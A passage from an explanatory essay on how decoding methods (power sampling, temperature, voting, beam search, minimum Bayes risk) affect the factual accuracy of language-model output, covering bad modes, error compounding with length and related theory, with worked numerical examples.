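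They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, which helped only some of them. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 and no better than low temperature on GPQA. The base Qwen model collapsed into very short answers, which tend to be more probable under the power distribution because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. The training loss equals the distance from the power distribution minus an unknown constant, so it shows whether a model is getting closer but not how far away it still is.

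Two other 2026 results complicate the claim that simple selection is enough. Zhou and colleagues improved the Metropolis–Hastings method by rewriting from points where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises, such as the choice of a proof strategy. In most settings, their method beat picking the most probable of several answers while using a similar number of tokens. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models on the output of a power sampler, which raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points over the same model without that training, at the same temperature.

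The second result is easier to reconcile with Talwar and colleagues' account than it looks. The training included a term that kept each next-token distribution near its low-temperature version, and an adjustment that stopped short answers from gaining an advantage. The models improved a great deal, but their sharpening corresponded to exponents between about 1.2 and 2 rather than the target of 4, so they did not closely match the power distribution.

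All these experiments test reasoning, mostly in mathematics, programming and science, rather than factual recall. In a long calculation, a bad early step may lead to text that has no very probable continuation, which lowers the probability of the whole string. A wrong birth year followed by a full stop does not lower the string's probability in this way. If a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, raising the probabilities to any power leaves the dates equally likely. If the spread is slightly uneven for irrelevant reasons, sharpening only makes the model repeat the same unfounded guess more often.

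### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose someone asks who wrote a certain comic story, and the correct answer is Mark Twain, the pen name of Samuel Clemens. The model gives "Mark Twain" a probability of 0.18, "Twain" 0.16 and "Samuel Clemens" 0.14. It gives the wrong answer, "Bret Harte", 0.30, and spreads the rest over other names. "Bret Harte" is the most probable string, but the three names for the correct author have a total probability of 0.48.

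Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests in which a model scores the text of each option and the most probable one is chosen. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, and so rank "Whirlpool bath" below "Puddle". They also report that GPT-3 correctly scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "Canada" higher when the other option read "U.S. of A.".

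Ordinary sampling is not affected by this competition, since it draws one of the correct wordings 48% of the time in the Twain example. Sharpening strings makes the problem worse. With an exponent of 2, the three correct wordings have a combined weight of 0.078 and "Bret Harte" has 0.090, so the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. With an exponent of 4, it is almost four times as likely. Sharpening therefore helps when wrong answers are scattered, but hurts when the right answer has more wordings than its main rival.

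Holtzman and colleagues compensated for rare wordings by dividing each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question, after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that this score need not pick the likeliest meaning. To find that, one has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option, which is the same sum that the collapsing function B defines. Nobody can list every wording, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simple test for when the omission is harmless. Competition cannot change the answer if

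1 − (total probability of the listed options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the runner-up).

If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", that option would still trail at 0.45. In the Twain example, a test listing only "Mark Twain" and "Bret Harte" would leave 0.52 for other strings, and the gap between the two names would be 0.12. Competition between strings with the same meaning could therefore decide which option scores higher.

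When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and gave instruction-tuned models two worked examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions. This competition matters less in modern multiple-choice tests than it did in 2021, but users' open questions don't come with a list of wordings to choose from.

### Voting on meanings

The usual fix for open-ended questions is self-consistency voting, in which the software samples many answers, groups them by meaning, and returns the most common meaning. In the Twain example, a single sample is right 48% of the time. With 50 samples, the correct author wins the vote more than 90% of the time, even though "Bret Harte" remains the most common string. The winning answer's share of the votes is the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

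Voting works especially well in arithmetic because wrong calculations tend to end in different numbers. But it only finds the model's leading answer, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is false. If the correct meaning has a probability of 0.40 and one wrong meaning has 0.45, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a large enough vote is almost never right. Wang and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where confident leading answers were often wrong, suggest how common this can be. If the model never learned a person's birthday, a vote picks whichever date happened to come up most often.

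Voting also requires the samples to have comparable answers. In the bridge example, a vote on war or peace returns peace, while a vote on the exact wording returns "During wartime". Long texts are harder still, because two biographies rarely agree on every detail. Voting on each detail separately can produce a person who doesn't exist. Suppose the model is unsure which of three people with the same name a user means:

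- a woman born in York in 1921, with probability 0.4
- a woman born in Leeds in 1935, with probability 0.3
- a woman born in Hull in 1935, with probability 0.3

The winning year is 1935 and the winning town is York, but nobody on the list was born in York in 1935.

### Temperature and factual accuracy

Decoding settings should matter a great deal for a calibrated model with moderate confidence, because it makes fewer errors when it always gives its most probable answer than when it samples. They should matter far less for an overconfident model that gives its most probable answer on 95% of draws, because sampling rarely changes the answer. Many post-trained models are closer to the overconfident case.

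The best recent evidence on rare facts is consistent with this. Pan and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions about details on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Models had to answer from memory and, ideally, give both versions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 in four open models changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point. The share of failures (wrong answers and admissions of ignorance) fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points in three models and rose by 0.9 points in the fourth.

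Results are similar when the prompt supplies the information. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. For most models, the score for similarity to the reference answer changed by no more than 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the temperature rose. Similarity is only a rough guide to truth, since a sentence with one wrong date can closely resemble the correct one.

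Roig (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asking 35 open models questions about supplied documents. Some questions were about people or things the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature of 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, document length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53%. Roig takes the second result as evidence that following the usual advice to set the temperature to zero can increase hallucination.

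That conclusion doesn't follow from the count. Roig tested three temperatures above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of the three would come out best about 75% of the time. Zero did better than chance on both fabrication and accuracy. The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. The stronger argument against zero is that with long documents it made some models repeat themselves endlessly, up to 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1.

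*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* appears to show a much larger effect. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 while five models answered factual questions from memory, and some models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But they used only questions that each model had answered correctly at a temperature of 0, so accuracy couldn't rise. This excluded questions that greedy decoding gets wrong and sampling sometimes gets right. The experiment shows how well a model's correct answers hold up as the temperature rises, and that temperatures well above 1 are risky, but it can't show which setting gives the fewest errors overall.

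These three studies by Pan, Roig and Fastowski and their colleagues varied temperature but not truncation. The effect of truncation on factual errors is less well documented, but arithmetic suggests that it depends on how the model spreads its probability. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 97% probability to its leading answer on each of a group of questions. Unrestricted sampling is right about 94% of the time, and a top-p of 0.95 raises that to 97% by removing every other answer. If the model instead assigns 20% to each of five possible birthplaces, the same setting keeps all five, and the sampled answer is still wrong 80% of the time.

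## Why the single most probable string is often a bad one

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, roughly ten million times lower. Yet nobody should expect to ever see this coin land heads 100 times in a row. Exactly 60 heads comes up in about 8% of runs, because more than 10²⁸ different sequences contain 60 heads.

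Information theorists call the sequences that do come up the typical set. The information content of a string is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the entropy H is the average information content, here 0.673 per toss. A sequence y of n tosses is typical if

|−(1/n) log p(y) − H| ≤ ε

for some small margin ε. With a margin of 0.041, the typical sequences are those with 50 to 70 heads, which make up about 97% of runs. A run of 100 heads has an information content of only 0.511 per toss, so it falls outside. As runs get longer, the typical set's share approaches 100%, however small the margin.

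Similarly, the most probable token in a text may be likely to be drawn at any one step, but random sampling hardly ever picks it hundreds of times in a row. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) use the theorem about typical sets as an analogy in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They explain that it doesn't strictly apply to language models, because a model's predictions can depend on everything written so far and its texts come to an end.

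### The empty translation

The best evidence that modes are often bad, and not just rare, came from machine translation. Translation software usually looked for the mode with beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step. Researchers had noticed that very wide beams (large k) found translations that were more probable but worse. However, nobody knew what the true modes looked like.

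Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable outputs. Each added token lowers a string's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences they tested, the most probable German translation was empty, containing only the end-of-text token.

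The modes, or most probable translations, scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search with k = 10 scored 30.3. It did well because it often failed to find the mode, missing it for 58% of sentences. The modes were worst for long sentences, and almost every sentence over 40 tokens had an empty one. Even with a stronger model, the mode was empty for a quarter of the test set.

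Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that such results count more against searching for the mode than against the models. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On the test sets, the beam-search output was among the samples for 44–49% of sentences in the German pairs, but only 5–8% in the other pairs. The empty string was among the samples for between 3% and 33% of sentences, usually appearing just once. They did not run an exact search, so they could not say how often the empty string was their models' mode, but the models clearly produced it rarely when sampled.

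Their samples also matched the length of human translations fairly well, while beam search tended to produce shorter translations. Single samples were still poor translations, and those from English into German scored 14 points lower than beam search on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation.

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that beam search made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce degenerate text. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) use Holtzman's test for repetition, which checks whether a text ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Repetitive text gets a high probability because it is predictable. Ten tokens with probability 0.99 together reduce a string's probability by less than one token with probability 0.9. *The Probabilistic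 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the likelihood trap and notes that such text carries almost no information. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), methods that always take the most probable continuation still tend towards repetition, though greedy decoding remains in wide use.

### More probable and less liked

People's ratings of generated text tend to rise with its probability up to a point and then fall, which Meister and colleagues call the probability-quality paradox. They propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the average for human language. Text is hard to follow when it carries much more information than that, and dull when it carries much less.

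To test this, they had people rate stories from a version of GPT-2. The best-liked stories had an information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-liked ones tended to have much less, meaning they were too probable. But when Wiher and colleagues compared five tasks, high probability went with low quality in stories and with high quality in translation. Also, the story raters were judging fluency and naturalness, and a false sentence can have both.

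### Three explanations for bad modes

Eikema and Aziz hold that the mode, the single most probable string, should not be the focus. When a model spreads its probability over a huge number of acceptable translations, the mode has such a small share that it is "essentially arbitrary". Other researchers think bad modes arise because models misestimate tiny probabilities. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, propose instead that a little noise in the training data is enough to give even a perfect model a bad mode.

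Their argument is short. Let a share ε of the training examples be noise, divided evenly among M bad strings, and let the rest be divided evenly among N good ones. A bad string is then the mode if

ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, or equivalently ε > M/(M + N).

A short sentence might have 20 good translations. If the noise consisted of 10 bad strings, it would have to make up a third of the data for one of them to become the most probable string. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, and then 10 bad strings would need only a share of 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were noise, a perfect model's most probable abstract would be bad, even though only one in a trillion of its samples would be.

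Yoshida and colleagues call this low-entropy noise because it always takes one of a few forms. Scattered errors have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the words in a collection of 100-word stories were misspelt at random, samples from a perfect model would average ten misspellings, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. The mode would have no misspellings, because at each position the correct spelling is more likely than a wrong one.

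Modes are better when a task has few acceptable outputs, as all three explanations predict. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network design for both. In grammar correction, the most probable string had an average probability of 40%, and wider beams did no harm.

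Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, tested an even narrower task, producing the right form of a word, in 90 languages. Their Transformer, the kind of network behind today's chat models, never gave the empty string the highest probability. An older type of model did when training data were scarce. For the West African language Zarma, with 56 training examples, the older model's most probable string was empty 81% of the time, which suggests that its probabilities were poorly estimated.

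The strongest evidence for misestimation comes from Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. They removed every empty translation from their training data, so noise of that kind could not be the cause. With a beam of 512, the empty string still came out on top for about half of their test sentences between English and German. They found two reasons:

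- **Label smoothing.** This common training technique moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. For a typical 20-token English translation, it lowered the log-probability from about −8.0 to −10.2. The empty string was at −8.9 without smoothing and −9.4 with it, so smoothing was enough to put it ahead.
- **A single end token.** The network represents the end of a text in the same way wherever it comes. Because the right length is uncertain, some probability spills over to lengths that never occur in the data, including zero.

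When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of German-to-English translations that were empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The translations were still about three quarters as long as the human ones, so some bias towards short text remained.

### What lies beneath the empty string

Requiring a certain length can make the most probable string a good one, which suggests that modes are not bad by nature. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable string of a given length, up to 12 tokens, in a Chinese–English translation model and a version of GPT-2 trained to finish short stories. The results were nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the required length left room for a full sentence. One headline about a bombing had an empty mode, but its most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

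Stahlberg and Byrne's own data also support this. They could run the slower search on 48% of their test set. On that portion, the most probable translations of the same length as the human ones scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search's 37.0. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty string ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth out of an astronomical number of possible strings.

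This is evidence against the view that modes are bad by nature, at least for short texts, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate. One of the Chinese sentences that Yoshida and colleagues tested means "Leave your parents to me", and its most probable 10-token translation was the fluent but incorrect "Leave it to me to trust my parents."

They also found exact modes for three 7-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 instructions. LLaMA, a base model from Meta, had an empty mode for 70.7% of them. Empty modes were much less common in two versions trained further on full responses, Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), but these had other bad modes. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 instructions, and Guanaco's often just copied part of the prompt.

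An exact search that excluded all these failures would have taken too much computation, so for LLaMA they used beam search guided by a classifier that estimated whether a partial text would lead to a good answer. People preferred the guided output in 55% of comparisons and ordinary beam search in 30%. This result is little evidence of what causes bad modes, because the classifier was trained on a general quality score and could have improved the answers in many ways.

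The most likely account combines misestimation and noise. Good long texts divide their probability among so many strings that a single fixed alternative with a probability of one in ten thousand can be more probable than any of them. In Shi and colleagues' models, that alternative came from misestimation. Yoshida and colleagues concede the same for their GPT-2 model, whose story data were clean. Noise is a more likely explanation for LLaMA's modes, since some were scraps of typesetting code like those found on the web. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, adds that a model has to spread its probability to cope with contexts it has never seen. This is plausible, but the paper is a position paper without experiments.

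### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model supplies predictions about what is possible, not about what anyone ought to say, as Aziz and Eikema (2025) put it in their slides *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*. Some rule has to turn the predictions into a choice. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the output that would be most useful on average, given everything the model considers possible. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which scores a candidate h on the supposition that y is the right answer. The software draws S samples y₁ to y_S, treats each one as a candidate, and picks the h with the highest value of

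(1/S) × Σ u(yₛ, h).

An empty string among the samples scores poorly because it resembles none of the others. A good translation scores well even if no other sample matches it word for word.

The answer MBR picks depends on the utility function u. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the ideal MBR choice is the mode. If u is 1 whenever two answers mean the same thing, the ideal choice is an answer whose meaning has the highest total probability. A function that gives partial credit can lead to a different answer. Say a model gives 1850 a probability of 0.30 as the year a church was built, and each year from 1921 to 1925 a probability of 0.14. If any answer within two years is good enough, MBR picks 1923, which has a 70% chance of being close. But 1923 has only a 14% chance of being the exact year, less than half the chance for 1850, so this utility function doesn't suit a writer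 who wants the safest exact claim.

Eikema and Aziz tried MBR with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility function. It easily beat single samples. Its average score over six translation directions on the test sets was 28.8, about the same as beam search at 28.6. It did better from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and worse from English into German (31.5 against 34.9). These scores somewhat overstate MBR's performance, because Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose its translations and to evaluate them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

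### From good text to true claims

The typical set is a poor guide to truth. Wagner and Abend's forecaster earns a point for each correct guess about the 60% coin, and so should always guess heads. Over 100 tosses, that scores 60 on average, while guessing a realistic sequence with 60 heads scores only 52. All heads is the best guess even though it looks nothing like a real run. Similarly, a realistic biography from an uncertain model contains mistakes, and a reader who wants facts is better off with the most likely value for each detail.

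For short factual questions, the mode is often the best guess. If each possible answer has only one wording, the most probable string is also the most probable claim, and an empty string is unlikely to be more probable than an answer of only a few tokens. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a single fact.

A false claim can be the most probable string if it is always repeated in the same words. If 99% of the texts on a subject state the truth in 1,000 equally common wordings, and 1% repeat a false slogan word for word, the slogan is about ten times as probable as any one true wording. Scattered factual errors are more like misspellings, and the most probable string leaves them out.

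The mode can even avoid a false claim that most samples make. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, answers "I don't know" 5% of the time, and otherwise picks a date at random. Each date has a probability of about 0.26%, so the mode is "I don't know", although about 95% of samples state a false date. Greedy decoding would miss this mode because most months have a probability of about 8% as the first word, compared with 5% for "I". It would start with a month and produce a made-up birthday.

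The LLaMA variants from 2023 seem to be the largest models whose exact modes anyone has published, so it is unclear how often current chat models have bad modes. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested newer models less directly. They compared probability with correctness in Qwen and Olmo models of up to about 8 billion parameters, on six benchmarks that included mathematics, science and medical questions. They used beam search with at most three beams and picked the most probable of up to 32 samples, which favours high-probability strings but does not reach the mode.

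Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were usually right more often, especially in mathematics. But when Zenn and Geiping changed the decoding settings to get more probable answers, accuracy rose about as often as it fell. Among repeated answers to one question, the more probable ones were not reliably better either. This is probably because differences in probability between questions largely reflect how well the model knows the material, while differences between answers to the same question also reflect length and wording. A high string probability can therefore help a user decide which questions to trust a model on, but it helps much less in choosing among the model's answers to one question.

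## Whether errors must compound as a text grows

In pretraining, a language model always predicts the next token of a text that people wrote. When it generates, it continues a text that includes its own earlier tokens. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Once a model has written something slightly odd, its training data may not contain similar text, so its next predictions may be worse and the text may drift further from anything a person would write.

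The idea that errors compound comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying recordings of an expert. An expert driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how many errors this could cause, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose a program errs with probability 0.001 at each step while it is on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps it makes about 4.9 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if each error were isolated. Over 200 steps it makes about 19. In this worst case, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of errors.

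In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues addressed the same mismatch in neural networks that generate sequences, and proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling.

### The argument for exponential decay

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, turned this worry into a case against language models as such. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, lets e be the probability that any produced token "takes us outside of the set of correct answers". For an answer of n tokens,

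P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. LeCun concludes on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025. He prefers a design that first searches for a good answer in an abstract representation and then puts it into words.

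Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concedes that independence is "a very strong assumption".

The argument can do without independence, however, as the earlier example of a biography with ten details did. If eₜ is the risk at token t, given that every earlier token stayed inside the set of correct answers, then

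P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ),

which is close to exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)) when the risks are small. If the total risk keeps growing without limit as the text gets longer, the chance of a correct answer falls to zero. If the total levels off, so does the chance. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the total risk grows.

The same arithmetic would apply to a program that did not write one token at a time, as Kalai and colleagues' point about composing whole sentences implies.

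### Where the risk lies

Many tokens carry almost no risk. After "the United States of", nearly any model will write "America". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that errors gather at a small number of key tokens, such as those that state a fact or choose a line of reasoning. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

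where e_non, the error rate on the other tokens, approaches zero as the context grows. If only 100 of 1,000 tokens carry a risk of 0.001 and the rest carry none, the chance of a correct answer is 90% instead of 37%.

That improvement comes from removing nine tenths of the risk, not from concentrating it. If the risk were concentrated in a tenth of the tokens but the average per token stayed the same, each key token would have an error rate of 0.01, and the chance of an error-free text would again be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. How much errors compound in a longer text therefore depends on how the number of key tokens grows. The table shows this for a text that grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, starting with 100 key tokens that each have a risk of 0.001.

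| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens at n = 10,000 | Chance of a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 37% |
| With the square root of length | 316 | 73% |
| With the logarithm of length | 133 | 88% |
| None | 100 | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that one of the slower kinds of growth applies, but their evidence does not establish it. They rely mainly on a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is constant, the number of these tokens grows in proportion to length, so the decay is still exponential, only slower. The measure also misses some of the riskiest tokens, such as the year after "She was born in", which may need no distant context but which a model can easily get wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same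 benchmark.

They also argue that uniform compounding can't explain why voting over several samples improves accuracy, as it did by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K in one well-known case. But voting helps whenever the wrong answers are scattered, regardless of how the errors arose.

The number of key decisions probably levels off in some tasks as the text grows. A proof may depend on a handful of ideas, after which the rest is routine. But in a biography, each extra sentence usually adds another claim that could be false, so the total risk of error keeps growing as long as the model adds facts.

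### What happens after an error

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths between 100 and 500 words, then split each biography into single facts and had a language model check them against Wikipedia and Google results. The checker agreed with human judges 89% of the time. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. In descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

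The error rate therefore rises with length in this case. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call facts exhaustion. A short biography uses the facts the model has learned best, and a longer one has to include details it has learned less well. In support, they found that accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

They found little sign that one error causes another. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1, and between facts further apart it was close to zero. They also planted errors, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and let the model continue. This cut the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall with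 the planted error (91.2%) than without it (90.8%).

This is good evidence against the idea that one error makes the rest of a text go wrong, at least when the error is small. But a date of birth that is off by a year has little bearing on an actor's later films, and naming the wrong profession in the first sentence might have led to far more errors. In some settings, false claims can lead a model to make further false claims. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of models that plan sequences of software tools, describes early wrong choices as particularly harmful because later steps depend on them.

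The biographies also show that LeCun's conclusion can hold even where his mechanism fails. They averaged about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 90.8% of those facts had support. If errors were independent and equally common for every person, only about 0.3% of the biographies would have no error after the first sentence. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to be concentrated in the biographies of obscure people. Still, a long list of facts can easily contain a mistake without going off course.

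Recovery helps more when only the end of the text matters. Miranda describes an alternative model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. Suppose a language model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01. As the text grows, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91%. This plausibly describes a calculation in which the language model notices a slip, goes back and reaches the right answer. Arbuzov and colleagues call such self-correction routine, though the main evidence they cite for it is an online discussion. Miranda proposes testing the two models by measuring how success rates change with length.

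By LeCun's definition, a slip that the model later repairs never left the set of correct answers, so recovery lowers e, the chance that a given token leaves that set. But a false date in a biography stays in the text unless the model retracts it, even if everything after it is accurate.

An external checker can make otherwise permanent errors repairable. For example, the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step, and the software writing the proof can then try another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that occasional correction by a perfect checker can limit accumulated error. It also argues that error builds up less when tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, as in much code, than when every part of a text depends on every other.

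### When log loss protects long texts

Ross and Bagnell's result assumes a program trained to minimise its number of wrong actions. Language models are trained to minimise log loss instead, and Foster and colleagues prove that this can stop errors from compounding with length.

Suppose a developer has a finite set Π of candidate models, one of which is exactly the distribution of real text. Training picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on n independent documents. In the form given by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

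D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of real documents and the model's documents, and D² is the sum of (√p(y) − √q(y))² over all possible documents y. If each document gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for no false claims and 0 otherwise, the model's documents score on average at most D below real ones.

For example, with a million candidates, a million documents and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.006, regardless of how long the documents are. If 95% of real documents are free of false claims, then at least 94.4% of the model's are too.

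Small errors can add up to more in a longer document, but longer documents also give training more evidence. A candidate that is slightly wrong at every token incurs a little extra log loss each time. These losses also add up over a long document, so training is more likely to reject that candidate.

The bound depends on the number of candidates. If the model used separate weights for each position, the logarithm of that number would grow in proportion to length, and the penalty would return. Transformers avoid this by using the same weights at every position.

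Facts also enlarge the set of candidates. To allow for any combination of birthdays for N people, the developer needs 365ᴺ candidates, a number whose natural logarithm is about 5.9N. The bound is then uninformative until there are at least twelve times as many documents as people. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday will still get it wrong, however much it writes.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about length on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between the imitator and the expert did not widen as the task got longer. In simplified experiments with transformers that generate text, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

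### When no candidate fits the text

A network of limited size can't exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet. Statisticians call a set of candidate distributions misspecified if it leaves out the true one, and the guarantee above can fail badly when the set is misspecified.

Suppose every document has 100 words, and 99% of documents are entirely in English and 1% entirely in French. Among models that have no memory and so choose the language of each word separately, the one with the lowest log loss makes each word French with probability 0.01, the overall frequency of French words. Only 37% of the documents it generates are entirely in English, and practically all the others mix the two languages, which no real document does.

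A model that made each word French with probability 0.0001 would be better, since 99% of its documents would be entirely in English. But its log loss on the rare French documents is very high, which brings its average to 0.092 per word. The model that mixes languages averages 0.056, so training favors it, even though its squared Hellinger distance from real text is 0.80, compared with 0.02 for the better model.

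Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when no model gives extremely low probabilities. In their construction, some candidate has a squared distance of at most ε², but minimizing log loss picks one whose squared distance is at least of the order of ε²H for documents of H tokens, until it reaches a constant. They also prove that with any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, the squared distance in the worst case exceeds the best candidate's by a factor proportional to length.

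A method that compares candidates on whole documents can avoid the growth, so the training data contain the necessary information, but the method requires an optimisation that is impractical for real models. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied simplified models whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can do substantially better than the token-based methods. Their own efficient algorithm can reduce the factor by any chosen constant, but only for a vocabulary of two tokens. These are all worst-case results, which show that error grows with length for some distributions of text but leave open whether English is one of them.

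Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, dispute how to interpret the growth in error found by Rohatgi and colleagues. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole documents, the quantity that log loss minimises. On this measure, training gets within a constant factor of the best candidate at any length. Only the remaining error grows with length, and it shrinks with more training data. They therefore call the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found an artifact of the Hellinger distance.

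In the bilingual example, both results hold and the Hellinger distance is more informative. The model that mixes languages is the best candidate by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its divergence from real text is 5.5 at 100 words and grows roughly in proportion to length. Training can therefore find the best candidate and still end up far from real text. A small Hellinger distance directly limits how many more bad documents the model writes than people do. The corresponding limit from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Pinsker's inequality, gives no information once the divergence reaches 2.

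### Measuring drift by entropy

To see whether real models drift, researchers compare a model's average log loss on human text with its average log loss on its own text, which is its entropy. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is higher, the model's text tends to be incoherent, and if it is lower, repetitive.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced this test and proved how large the gap could be. Suppose the model's log loss on human text exceeds the lowest possible value by at most ε per token, over documents of T tokens with a vocabulary of size M. After a small adjustment that rules out zero probabilities,

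|log loss − entropy per token| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

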